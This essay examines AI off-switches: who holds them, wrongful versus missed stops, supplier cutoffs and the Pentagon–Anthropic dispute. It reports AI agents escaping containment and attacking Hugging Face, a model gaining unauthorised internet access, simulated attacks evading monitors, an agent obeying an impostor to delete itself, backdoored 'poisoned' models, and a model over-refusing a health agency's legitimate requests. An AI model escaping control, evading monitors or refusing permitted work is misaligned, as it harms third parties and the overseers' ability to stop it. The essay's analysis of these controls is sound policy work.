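# When One Party's AI Off-Switch Is Another Party's Vulnerability

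## What an off-switch is and who stands on each side of it

An off-switch for an AI system is the legal and technical power to stop the system, or someone's access to it, from outside. Journalists and legislators usually call it a "kill switch", though large AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Several organisations each control a part. The developer trains a model and usually controls access to it, a cloud provider rents out the computers, and a chip maker designs the hardware inside them. Governments can give orders to all of these companies.

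An off-switch protects people if the AI system becomes dangerous. It also puts everyone who depends on the system at risk, because a thief could take the switch and its rightful owner could misuse it or make a mistake. Whether the protection outweighs the risk depends largely on how much the switch can shut down and how often the people who control it make wrong decisions.

### Holder, subject and third party

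The holder of an off-switch is any party that can use it or order its use, and these may be different organisations. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the organisation with technical control over a stop its "intervention owner" and notes that this need not be the developer. A government that orders a cloud company to close an account is also a holder, even though its officials don't operate the equipment.

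The subject is the party whose work stops. Usually this is a deployer, an organisation that runs a model in its own work or products, such as a hospital or a bank. The subject is not the AI system. Whether a stop could wrong the system is a separate question. Alexander and Simon (2026) conclude in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the law could require an off-switch even in an AI with legal rights, provided that the stop is a reversible suspension that preserves the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state. Reversibility also matters to human subjects, because a firm recovers from a suspended account far more easily than from a deleted one.

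Third parties are the people a stop protects. Often they have no contract with the holder or the subject and no say in what either does. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems already in operation, describes a case from July 2026. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company that had no part in the test. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion before anyone there knew where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later.

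OpenAI was both holder and subject in that episode because it controlled the agents and a stop would have interrupted its own research. Many businesses want such a switch for their own agents. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example of a financial agent that misroutes transactions, which the business disables until it has restored a working configuration. A company in that position bears the losses from its own false alarms. The conflict starts when one party decides whether to stop an agent and another bears the losses from that decision.

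### Three layers at which a stop can act

**The developer's layer.** Most customers don't have a copy of the model they use. Their software sends each request to servers, along with a key that identifies the account. The servers check the key, run the model and return the output. The developer can therefore revoke one customer's key or withdraw the model from everybody. Axios describes a Salesforce product that offers finer control, letting an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

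OpenAI has published an unusually concrete account of such a stop, though it covers the company's internal research rather than its customers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the steps. A monitoring system sends the suspect job's identifier to Control Room. When that job next requests model output, the serving software finds that it no longer has permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the serving software rejects every request until the service returns.

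Perez points out that a model only produces output, and ordinary software turns that output into an email or a payment. Whoever holds the off-switch can therefore stop these actions without the model's cooperation by revoking the software's credentials, provided they control the software and know about all the credentials.

A developer can shut down a model directly only on servers it controls. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot revoke access. A closed model can also run outside its developer's control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of emergency shutdowns, describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model's weights, modifies the model for cyber operations and runs it on hardware in a leased data centre. The developer's contract restricts what the firm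 may build and sell, but gives the developer no means of stopping the resulting agent.

**The cloud provider's layer.** A firm's AI agent needs a computer to run on, and somebody else may own that computer. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) lists what American cloud companies control for their foreign customers: accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure. Suspending an account locks the customer out at once. Withdrawing computing power stops whatever the customer was running, including an open-weight model that its developer could not shut off. Withholding updates does harm more slowly, because the software keeps running with unrepaired security flaws.

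Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting one chip in the cloud with disconnecting a whole data centre, which may also serve customers who have nothing to do with the incident. A cloud provider also cannot remotely switch off a machine that it does not run. NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, tells its members that disconnecting a cloud user is simple, whereas stopping a system on the user's own premises requires remote access and a user who does not disable it. An "air-gapped" system has no connection to outside networks, so remote access is impossible. Its supplier can still refuse to deliver the next update or spare part, but cannot stop the system immediately.

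How much these gaps matter depends on where a dangerous system is running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutdown fairly straightforward while the system remains in data centres. Once it has spread across personal computers, they are unsure anyone could stop it, and they suggest studying measures such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

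Every model needs chips, whoever holds its weights, so some engineers and policy researchers have proposed chips that run only with valid permission. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating license" for advanced AI chips, according to Axios. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a simple version in which an authority sends each chip a message every minute and the chip stops working if a message fails to arrive. The authority can therefore cut somebody off by no longer sending the messages.

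On an isolated network, a chip that waits for a stop command would keep running, because no command could reach it. A chip that needs regular renewals would stop unless someone carried in new permissions by hand. Neither design would affect chips that lack the function, including those already in use. The technology is also immature. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware controls on chip use their lowest readiness rating, while Axios reports that versions exist but need hardening against determined attackers.

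Stopping a system at any layer does not undo what it has already done. If an agent has stolen a password, for example, the password is still compromised after the agent is shut down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that when other people and programs have already acted on a system's outputs, switching off the original system may help without halting the wider process.

### Cutting off a service and compelling its data

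Chavez separates two worries that foreign customers of American technology often treat as one. The first is the kill switch, the power to disable a service. The second, which he calls the "long arm", is the power to make a provider hand over data it holds abroad or assist in surveillance. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, raised both at a press conference in June 2026. She said Europe wanted to ensure "nobody has a kill switch" over its critical systems, then criticised the CLOUD Act, an American law about access to data.

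Only the power to cut off a service is an off-switch. The power to compel access to data rests on different laws and calls for different defences. American cutoffs rely mainly on sanctions and on export controls, the rules under which a government can forbid the supply of technology to foreign places or persons, while compelled access relies on criminal procedure and intelligence law. If only the customer holds the encryption key, an order to produce stored files yields scrambled text, but the customer can still lose the whole service. A spare copy with a second provider helps against a cutoff but does not protect secrecy, and it may give investigators another company to ask. The subject of a cutoff also finds out immediately, whereas American secrecy orders can keep a customer from ever learning that its provider disclosed its data.

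### Wrongful stops and missed stops

A wrongful stop is a cutoff that the danger did not justify, whether the cause was misuse, theft of the switch or honest error. A missed stop is a failure to stop a system that someone should have stopped. Perez finds both failures in the emergency button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the button. He died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders.

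At least one AI agent has already been shut down by someone with no authority over it. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists larger versions of this problem among its open research questions, including human hackers breaking into a national or international off-switch and a misaligned AI using it to shut down other AI activities.

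Missed stops are harder to count. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. That overstates the number of missed stops, because in some incidents nobody could have intervened in time. Where a stop was possible, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, but no clear authority to do so. The technical means were mostly missing in cases involving vehicles and robots.

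A holder can miss fewer necessary stops by acting on weaker evidence, but it will then make more wrongful ones. OpenAI accepts that trade for serious alerts in its research. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI itself bears most of the losses from these pauses. A developer that would lose revenue or ground to competitors by stopping has reason to wait for stronger evidence, and Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial. A holder that loses nothing when somebody else's work stops is biased toward stopping it.

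### One switch, valued from two sides

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a system has a 1% chance each year of causing a dangerous event, and that a stop would avert 1,000 units of harm. The subject would bear 5% of that harm and third parties the rest. Each year there is also a 2% chance of a wrongful stop, which would cause 100 units of harm to the subject and none to anyone else.

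| | Expected harm averted | Expected cost of wrongful stops | Net yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 2% × 100 = 2 | +8 |
| The subject alone | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | 2% × 100 = 2 | −1.5 |

The switch is clearly worth having, but the subject is right to object to it. Both sides can be rational and well informed and still disagree, because the subject bears the whole loss from mistakes and gets only a twentieth of the protection. The subject breaks even if the chance of a wrongful stop falls from 2% to 0.5%, for instance because several people must agree before the switch works. It also breaks even if the loss from a wrongful stop falls from 100 to 25, which a fallback (a substitute that keeps the subject working) might achieve. Alternatively, everyone else could compensate the subject by paying it 1.5 out of their gain of 9.5 and still come out well ahead.

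With the same numbers, people can disagree about how much evidence justifies a stop. Suppose an alert arrives and nobody can tell whether it is genuine. If everyone's losses count, a stop is worthwhile when the chance of real danger exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The subject would want to wait until that chance exceeded 2 in 3 if it counted only its own losses.

The calculation assumes that the switch always works and that a justified stop does no harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that where AI runs power grids or the financial system, even a necessary shutdown could do civilisation-scale damage. The calculation also treats wrongful stops as random accidents, whereas a holder who misuses the switch will pick the moment when it hurts most. It leaves out threats, which a holder can use to extract concessions from a subject without stopping anything. It also leaves out the resentment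 some subjects would feel at being in another's power, however rarely the holder used it, an objection philosophers discuss under the name of domination.

People disagree about who should hold the switch. Some would leave it with the supplier, who knows the system best, but customers such as the Pentagon say a supplier must not be able to halt their work. Others want governments to be able to order a shutdown, or want remote controls built into the chips. Opponents of chip controls regard any such switch as a weakness that an enemy will eventually find. Many governments outside the United States object less to the switch than to foreign control of it.

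## The case for letting the supplier stop its own system

Suppliers already hold most of the off-switches that work today. They argue that they should keep this power because they know their systems best, can see misuse that no single customer sees, can act within seconds, and will have to answer for the harm if they fail to act. The supplier is usually the developer, though a cloud or satellite company can be in the same position.

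### What a supplier can see, and how fast it can act

A developer learns things about its model that outsiders could hardly learn in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A regulator with only the original test results would have had no reason to act.

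The developer also has the model's weights, so it can watch the model's internal activity as well as its output. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors check that activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

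A supplier can know its system better than anyone else does and still miss attacks and weaknesses. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that half of the attacks evaded the monitors in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but it overhauled its response system after that incident, so the claim is weak evidence about the next one.

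The supplier's second advantage is that it can see activity across customers. An attacker can spread misuse over many accounts so that each looks harmless, and a bank or hospital sees only its own traffic. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to combine information from several accounts and look for users who are attempting cyberattacks, working on biological weapons or illicitly copying the model's abilities. Copying hurts OpenAI's business even when it endangers no one, so this monitoring protects the company's revenue as well as the public.

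A supplier can also stop its own system quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes Control Room, the company's 35-second halt system, which works even if the researcher who wrote a job included no way to stop it. This matters because some research jobs use too many agents for anyone to check their actions one by one. 日本時事新聞 mentions a job in which OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

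Deciding to stop an AI system can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited internet access that it should not have had. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for roughly another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. Control Room shortens only the step between the order and the halt, so a faster switch would have saved little time if most of those hours were spent deciding.

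OpenAI's system now pauses work without waiting for a human decision if a research model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A government would find it hard to match this from outside, because it would have to learn of the problem, reach a decision and then send its order to OpenAI's staff.

### Who answers for the harm

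On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorised cyberattacks (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). If courts hold a developer responsible for what its agents do, it seems only fair that the developer should be able to stop them. A law that denied developers an off-switch but still held them liable would punish them for harm they could not prevent.

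The same lawsuit shows a weakness in the argument, which is that a supplier that controls the evidence can make itself harder to hold to account. California's attorney general also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

Liability also gives suppliers more reason to avoid missed stops than wrongful ones. A supplier may owe third parties a great deal after a missed stop, whereas commercial contracts commonly cap what it owes a customer for an interruption. It also loses that customer's payments, but for a small customer these are trivial compared with the cost of a serious incident.

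### From the Seoul pledge to a working brake

Developers' promises to stop go back to May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, pointed out that the pledge had no legal force, defined no thresholds and did not bind companies that stayed away. The pledge also gave nobody a new way to stop a system that was already running. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

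Twelve companies went on to publish safety frameworks, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, as one shared element, a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. Each company writes its own conditions for halting, but Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements, which gives outsiders something to hold a company to.

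By late 2026, OpenAI had stopped work on its own models several times. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. It also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These decisions delayed products and research, so they are better evidence of willingness to stop than a pledge.

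They may have been smaller sacrifices than they seem, however. In August OpenAI moved its Astra models into higher-security environments, and in the following week the computing power assigned to them fell by 59.2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. A company that can redirect its computers like this has less reason to resist a stop on one model, but such a stop also does little to slow the company down.

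In all of these cases, OpenAI stopped its own work. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI says it already had separate ways to withdraw models from customers. How a company treats its own experiments is weak evidence of how it will treat a customer whose interests conflict with the company's.

### Four cutoffs that no government ordered

Critics object that a supplier can use the same switch for profit or politics. Chavez treats supplier discretion as a risk in its own right, citing SpaceX, which needed no American order to limit Ukraine's use of its satellites. Three cutoffs in 2025, one by Microsoft and two by Anthropic, also needed no such order, unlike Anthropic's withdrawal of two models under the June 2026 order.

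Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, after the Russian invasion of 2022. That September Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, saying it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had also limited Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones, because it had never intended the service for offensive purposes. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered coverage cut in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022, and that troops suddenly lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

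Ukrainian officials could appeal only to Musk, and he turned them down over Crimea. Starlink is not an AI system, but an army that relied on a developer's model could be in the same position.

Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off services to an Israeli military intelligence unit looks much more like the enforcement of a rule. In August, *The Guardian* and two partner outlets had reported that the unit, Unit 8200, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated for about six weeks, informed the Israeli defence ministry and disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited the company's ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft announced no appeal procedure, but the press coverage had given the unit warning, and *The Guardian* reported that it moved the recordings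 elsewhere within days of the first story.

This case supports the suppliers' claim that they act on principle, but it undermines their claim that they see misuse first. Journalists uncovered the surveillance. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using. A supplier that respects its customers' privacy will often be similarly limited in what it can see.

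Windsurf, a startup that sold a coding assistant, had a more plainly commercial dispute. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic said it was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf said it was willing to pay for full capacity, but Anthropic offered no formal appeal. The OpenAI deal collapsed, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained direct access to Claude.

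Refusing to supply a rival is ordinary business, but in safety terms this was a wrongful stop, because nobody had suggested that Windsurf was dangerous. Anthropic needed no special power to carry it out.

In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic said such companies could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use Claude to help build competing models. The rule took effect immediately, and Anthropic announced no appeal process. Because the rule depends on ownership, a company could not become exempt by showing good conduct.

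Anthropic's motives for the rule are harder to judge than its motives in the Windsurf case. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which suggests it was more than a commercial manoeuvre. But the rule also hindered competitors and matched the tougher China policy Anthropic was urging on the American government.

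Of the four cutoffs, only Microsoft's was based on a finding that the customer had broken a published rule. No supplier offered a formal appeal to anyone outside the company.

### Published terms and the freedom to refuse business

Suppliers reply that customers know the rules in advance. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, warn that people who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties, and promise "clear review processes". Published terms help a customer who wants to comply, but they would not have helped Windsurf, which Anthropic did not accuse of breaking any. The supplier also writes the terms and can change them, as Anthropic did for Chinese-owned firms.

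A supplier can also stop only part of its system. Microsoft left its cybersecurity services to Israel running, and OpenAI reserves some of its strongest capabilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for experts it has vetted. Withholding only a risky capability lets the rest of a customer's work continue, which reduces the damage if the supplier turns out to be wrong.

The best part of the reply is that developers should be free to refuse business. A developer legally required to keep serving every customer might have to keep running a system it believed was dangerous, or help with work it thought was wrong. Anthropic's limits on military use depend on this freedom. Customers have the same freedom, since they can choose another supplier.

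That last point holds only for customers who can switch to another supplier. Windsurf could steer its users to other models, or to other companies that sold access to Claude, but Ukraine's army could not replace a satellite network mid-offensive. Chavez suggests portability (the practical ability to move to another provider) and enforceable exit rights as partial remedies. Both would leave the supplier free to end the relationship while making the customer more likely to survive the loss.

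Customers could accept more of the supplier's power if emergency stops and commercial cutoffs followed different rules. An emergency stop can't wait for a hearing, so any review must come afterwards. A cutoff over ownership or competition is seldom urgent, so a customer can reasonably ask for notice and a chance to contest it first. But a supplier could call a commercial dispute an emergency. A customer accused of copying a model, for example, may be a security threat, a competitor or both. The supplier has an interest in how that customer is classified, so someone else would have to check its claim.

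## The case for customers who cannot be switched off: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Some customers want a supplier that has no power to interrupt their work, rather than one that only promises notice and a chance to appeal. The American military took this position in a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, and because the two sides went to court, much of the evidence is public. Anthropic turned out to have no means of stopping the model the military was already running. That addressed only part of the government's concern, because a supplier can also fail a customer by training a model badly for its needs or by refusing to provide the next one.

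### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms eventually allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in one of the two lawsuits, the Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. Its security agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

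The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon now insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that Congress had written the existing laws before AI could piece together so much information about so many people, so a use might be lawful and still do serious harm. The first reason draws on what a developer knows about its own system, but the second is an opinion about what the law should forbid, and a government can fairly reply that this is for legislators to decide.

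On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. As the California judge later observed, the second threat implied that the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

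Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 4 March the company received formal notice that he had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei a revised draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

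Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation, although Pentagon regulations assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. He was therefore judging whether Anthropic threatened national security while also bargaining with it. A customer, like a supplier, can have an interest in presenting a commercial dispute as an emergency.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

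Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because different courts hear challenges under the two laws. The federal court in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law in question covers adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, and that a company does not become such an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

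The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April declined to suspend the other designation. The judges were reluctant to manage the military's purchase of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Those two formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld the designation on 25 September. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over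 Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), those threats were a Russian software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence and two Chinese telecoms equipment makers.

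On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts, including as a subcontractor. The California ruling went against the wider ban on Anthropic's work for other agencies and against Hegseth's order that contractors boycott the company.

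Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and Anthropic never asked for that. A customer that distrusts its supplier can therefore stop buying without showing that the supplier is a saboteur. The courts disagreed about whether the government could also label the company a security threat and keep it out of other firms' military work.

### What the government feared

Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a March court filing in which the Pentagon warned that "Anthropic could attempt to disable its technology". The Pentagon said the company might also alter the model's behaviour before or during a military operation if it felt that someone was crossing its "red lines".

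Michael pointed to two incidents. At a meeting in December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Later, while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The second incident is weak evidence, because Michael named nothing the company did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

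In the telephone call, Anthropic was offering to relax its limits in particular cases, but the Pentagon saw a company that wanted to approve its operations. Both views are reasonable. An exception that requires the supplier's consent makes the contract more flexible, but it also means that an officer might have to wait to reach a company executive by phone.

The government's worry makes sense even if Anthropic would never have interfered. A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will keep working. If there is a real chance it won't, the commander has to pay to keep other people and equipment ready, whether or not the supplier ever acts. Voters can also remove the politicians who direct the military, but not a company's executives. Ukraine's army had already learned over Crimea that a supplier's objections can decide whether an attack goes ahead.

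### What Anthropic could and could not do

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations and, in April, its brief to the appeals court. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described how a model reaches a classified network. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluations, and the model goes into use only if it is approved. Anthropic does not supervise these evaluations and only responds to feedback.

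Once the model is running, Anthropic has "no back door or remote kill switch". Its staff cannot log in to change the model or shut it down, and they cannot see what users ask it. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. By contrast, the commercial version's safeguards can sometimes intervene while somebody is using it. Anthropic engineers with security clearances can work on a Pentagon system only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

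Anthropic also cannot slip in a change through an update. A Claude model does not change as people use it, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests. Anthropic even proposed contract language saying that it had no veto over operations.

Anthropic had an interest in saying all this, but the government, which ran the networks in question, offered no evidence against it and changed its own argument instead. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not [the Department of War's] true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned"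 model, one it had secretly trained to fail or misbehave.

### Stopping, refusing and withholding

The word "veto" covered three different powers in this dispute. A supplier may be able to stop a model that is already running. It can train a model to refuse certain work. It can also decline to renew a contract or provide the next model. Anthropic's technical answer rules out only the first power.

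On the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not stop Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, but whoever runs the computers could, and so could anyone with authority over the customer. The most abrupt cutoff in the dispute came from the customer's own government. On 27 February, some federal agencies lost access to Claude within hours of the president's order. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and by 2 March was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is much easier to do before a cutoff. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

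A developer decides what a model will refuse before handing it over, so those refusals remain even if the developer has no access later. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial version, whose restrictions suited the general public better than disease specialists. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the California judge saw no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. Still, a refusal can have the same effect on the user as a cutoff, even though the model keeps running.

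Testing offers some protection. The Pentagon's evaluators give a model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. They should find most ordinary refusals this way, at least in the tasks they think to try. A deliberately hidden fault, such as giving bad answers only when a particular phrase appears, would be much harder to find because nobody can try every possible input.

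The government was right that a poisoned model is possible, but it had much less reason to single out Anthropic. It conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model, and the judge noted that many of the military's software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. That left the question of whether Anthropic could be trusted. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly. This is a good argument about Anthropic's own motives, but it doesn't help the Pentagon choose among suppliers that all agree to its terms. The clause that Hegseth demanded wouldn't have helped either, because limiting or expanding what a customer may do with a model has no effect on what the model will do. The better protection is to test every supplier's models equally hard and to keep the old version running until the new one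 passes.

**Withholding.** Anthropic kept its full power to withhold, and its two limits depended on that power. The company couldn't see whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits and had no technical way to enforce them. If it learned of a breach from someone else, it could complain, sue or decline further business. None of these would have interrupted a model in use, and losing later versions would have hurt the Pentagon only gradually.

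Customers can prepare for losing an AI model if they have enough notice. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic cited this long phase-out as proof that there was no emergency, since nobody who feared imminent sabotage would keep the software for six months. The phase-out also suggests how dependent on Claude the Pentagon had become. A customer that needs 180 days to replace a model would be in serious trouble if it lost the model overnight, but it could manage if the supplier had to give 180 days' notice.

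Completely removing a company's power to withhold its AI would mean forcing it to work for a customer against its will. Hegseth came close to this when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act and, after blacklisting Anthropic, said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time. Most customers, such as hospitals, can't make such threats and will have to bargain for a notice period.

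### Hospitals, utilities and banks

The Pentagon's argument applies to any deployer whose work is dangerous to interrupt. A hospital that uses AI to sort urgent scans at night might have fewer radiologists on duty as a result. If the model stops, patients wait longer for a diagnosis. An electricity company that relies on a model to match supply with demand may need time to return to manual control, and it would have very little if the model stopped on the coldest evening of the year. A bank that loses its fraud detection must either let payments through unchecked or hold them all.

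In each case the stop hurts people who have no say in it. This makes the deployer's case stronger than if only its own profits were at stake, because third parties can be harmed by a stop as well as by a failure to stop. Even a justified stop hurts them, since the patients wait just as long if the model really was dangerous.

In the earlier invented example, the off-switch averted 10 units of harm a year on average, with a 1% yearly chance of a justified stop and a 2% chance of a wrongful one. If every stop, justified or not, does 100 units of harm, stops do an average of 3 units of harm a year, and the switch is clearly worth having. If each stop does more than about 333 units, the switch does more harm than it averts, counting everyone together.

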